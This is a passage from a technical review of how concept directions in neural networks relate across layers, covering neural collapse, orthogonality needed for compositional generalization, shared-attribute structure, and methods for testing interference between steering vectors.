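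Networks trained on harder tasks can fail to reach collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) finds neither equal angles nor vanishing spread in a network trained on ImageNet, and notes that vanishing spread tends to appear only on simpler datasets.

### Concepts outside the training labels

Neural collapse concerns the classes a network was trained to tell apart. According to *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), the collapsed features of a classifier with *K* classes lie in a subspace of *K* − 1 dimensions. A property that varies only within classes, such as whether a dog is indoors or outdoors, then has no direction in those features.

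A property that differs between classes still has a vector, but the angles between such vectors depend only on how the properties are distributed over the classes. Let *a*_c be the share of class *c* among examples with property A, minus its share among examples without it, and define *b*_c in the same way for property B. In a fully collapsed layer, the difference of means for A is Σ*a*_cμ_c, where μ_c is the mean of class *c*. Because the *a*_c sum to zero and the class means are equally far apart, the cosine between the vectors for A and B is

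Σ a_c b_c / √(Σ a_c² · Σ b_c²).

Take a classifier trained on equal numbers of dogs, bears, bicycles and buses:

| Property | Dog | Bear | Bicycle | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Large | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Has a three-letter name | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

The vectors for "animal", size and English word length are all perpendicular to one another, even though the classifier does not need word length. A comparison with arbitrary groupings of the same classes would show that properties the classifier does not need can also have orthogonal vectors, provided that the groupings overlap in the same way as the real properties.

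Most concepts that researchers study in language models, such as honesty, are not training labels either. Collapse around the labels therefore gives no reason to expect the vectors for these concepts to separate with depth, and it wouldn't directly explain the separation if they did.

### What compositional generalization requires

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* gives a theoretical argument that orthogonality between some concepts is useful. The argument starts from the ability to recognize familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person on top of a cat when the training images only show cats on people.

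Overlapping directions can prevent this. Suppose concepts A and B add vectors *a* and *b* of length one to the activations, and the cosine between them is 0.6. A classifier for A trains on three examples, one with neither concept, one with A alone and one with both. The boundary with the widest margin is perpendicular to *a* and halfway between the first two examples, so the classifier detects A in any activation whose dot product with *a* exceeds 0.5. An example with B alone has a dot product of 0.6, so the classifier wrongly detects A. If *a* and *b* were orthogonal, the dot product would be 0, which is below the threshold.

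The paper's proof covers yes-or-no concepts, a fixed encoder, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy loss. The training set contains either just over half of all combinations or one combination plus all those that differ from it in a single concept. The proof makes two demands on the classifiers:

- After training on any such set, they must classify every combination correctly.
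- They must give each input exactly the same probabilities, whichever of these sets they trained on.

Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Under the second demand, every training example must lie on the edge of that margin, so adding B cannot change the score for A. The weights of A's classifier must therefore be perpendicular to *b*. They are also parallel to *a*, so the two concept directions must be orthogonal. The activation for a combination must also be a sum of separate contributions, one from each concept.

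Requiring identical probabilities is a strong assumption, and the paper calls it an idealization. Classifiers can make correct decisions without exact orthogonality. In the example, with a cosine of 0.3, the classifier would still reject an input with only B, though less confidently than an input with neither concept. The proof also concerns the representation that the classifiers take as input, so it does not imply that cosines fall steadily across earlier layers.

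Real models fit the theory only partly. In image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, a sum of one component per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant directions, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions of different concepts were nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions within a single concept.

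To test the link with generalization, the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Encoders whose activations were closer to a sum of components had higher accuracy on all three datasets. This result supports additive structure more directly than orthogonality, because the comparison did not use the cosines between concepts. The link could also arise because generally better encoders score higher on both measures.

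### When related concepts should share directions

The theorem requires orthogonality between different concepts, such as colour and shape, but not between values of the same concept, such as red and blue. For ordered values, orthogonality would be a drawback, because mutually orthogonal vectors for 3, 4 and 5 would not represent that 4 lies between the other two. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained small transformers to infer a number *k* from pairs such as "5, 9" and "3, 7", where *k* is 4. The internal vectors for different values of *k* lay almost on a line, and moving along the line changed the inferred value roughly in proportion.

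Combinations that share an attribute should also have similar vectors. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input has one of two colours and one of four shapes, and each of the eight combinations has its own label. The training objective treats "red circle" and "red square" as no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star". Early in training, the similarity between activations nevertheless followed the number of attributes the inputs shared, almost perfectly in some models. With further training, especially in the larger models, this structure faded and all eight combinations moved towards equal separation.

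The difference between the two ideal arrangements is easy to calculate:

| | Similarity follows shared attributes | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine if colour or shape is shared | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Cosine if neither is shared | −0.60 | −0.14 |
| Mean absolute cosine of the eight vectors | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Gap between red and blue squares along the red–blue direction for circles | 1.26 | 0 |

The last row describes a probe trained to tell red from blue using only circles. The probe also works on squares in the first arrangement but is useless for them in the second. From the first arrangement to the second, the vectors become more orthogonal by the usual measure, but the representation loses the structure that lets what is learned about red circles apply to red squares. The cosine between the overall colour vector and a shape vector is zero in both arrangements, so it doesn't reveal this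 loss. Held-out examples of red circles wouldn't reveal it either, so the probe has to be tested on new combinations of colour and shape.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the collapsed arrangement was generally strongest in the last layers. In the colour-and-shape language, the shared-attribute structure could remain in earlier layers after it had weakened in the last one. A depth profile of the eight vectors could therefore fall because the later layers lose shared structure. In two more complex languages, the upper layers often showed both kinds of structure. These models trained on small datasets for thousands of epochs, unlike most large language models, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

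When concepts are related, overlap that stays flat or rises with depth is therefore not a sign of poor representation. Vectors for parent and child categories should overlap, as should those for similar emotions, and word co-occurrence can create such overlap without any later processing.

### Testing for interference

The most direct test of separation changes one concept and measures what happens to the others. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports such a test on the language model Gemma-2-27B. One prompt asked for the capital of the country in which a city lies, without naming the country. Another asked for the calling code of the country in which a university lies. The researchers copied the output of two attention heads from the model's run on the second prompt into its run on the first. If these heads represent the country separately from the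 type of answer, the model should give the capital of the second country.

That capital was among the model's ten most likely answers in at least 73% of cases and ranked first in more than 40%. Without the intervention, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. This is good evidence that the model can change the country while keeping the type of answer. But the evidence comes from one pair of heads and doesn't show that a lower cosine reduces interference.

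The evidence on that link is mixed:

- *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) finds that the vectors for language and conciseness are nearly orthogonal, which fits its finding that steering can combine attributes. The cosines between different languages start at about 0.6 to 1.0 and fall in later layers.
- *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same pair of attributes can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. It concludes that choosing a single layer for steering changes the pattern of interference without eliminating it.
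- *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared test samples for the same concept. The similarity of their difference vectors was unrelated to how much their required steering strengths differed (correlation −0.034).

Erogullari and colleagues report that inserting or removing a concept with their orthogonalized vectors affects correlated concepts less. They left the networks unchanged, so the improvement comes from choosing better directions and doesn't show that one layer separates the concepts more clearly than another.

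A test of refinement across depth needs to measure interference at several layers:

1. Estimate the concept vectors from one set of examples and keep other examples for the test.
2. Add each vector at each layer, and adjust its strength until the intended concept changes by a fixed amount. Multiplying a unit vector by the standard deviation of the activations at that layer, as *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) does, gives a reasonable starting strength.
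3. Measure the change in every other concept from the model's outputs.
4. Divide the average size of the unwanted changes by the intended change.
5. Repeat the test with matched random vectors, to see how much any disturbance of that size affects the other concepts.

Using the concept vectors themselves for the third step would make the test circular, because adding *v*_A changes an activation's dot product with *v*_B by exactly their cosine if both vectors have length one. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) compares whole responses instead. It measures the shift between the text embeddings of the original and steered responses, then computes the cosines between the shifts caused by different steering vectors. Rating each concept separately would also show which concept changed by mistake.

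Another problem with comparing layers is that a change made late in the network passes through fewer layers, so it has less opportunity to affect other concepts. Interference could therefore fall with depth even if the angles had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing pairs of concepts within the same layer. If pairs with smaller absolute cosines interfere less, and this also holds across models, the angles are more likely to matter. Pairs of unrelated concepts make the fairest test, because with related ones, such as happiness and optimism, increasing one should probably increase the other.

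None of the studies discussed here combines a test of interference with a layer-matched null for the cosines. Zeng and colleagues come closest by correlating the cosines between steering vectors with steering success, but their baseline is isotropic, and they measure alignment between text and image vectors for the same concept, not separation between different concepts. Some of their vectors are also unreliable. Vectors computed from two halves of their data usually had a cosine of at least 0.91, but the value was only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial image vectors in two of the models. Noise of that size would weaken any measured relation between angles and behaviour.
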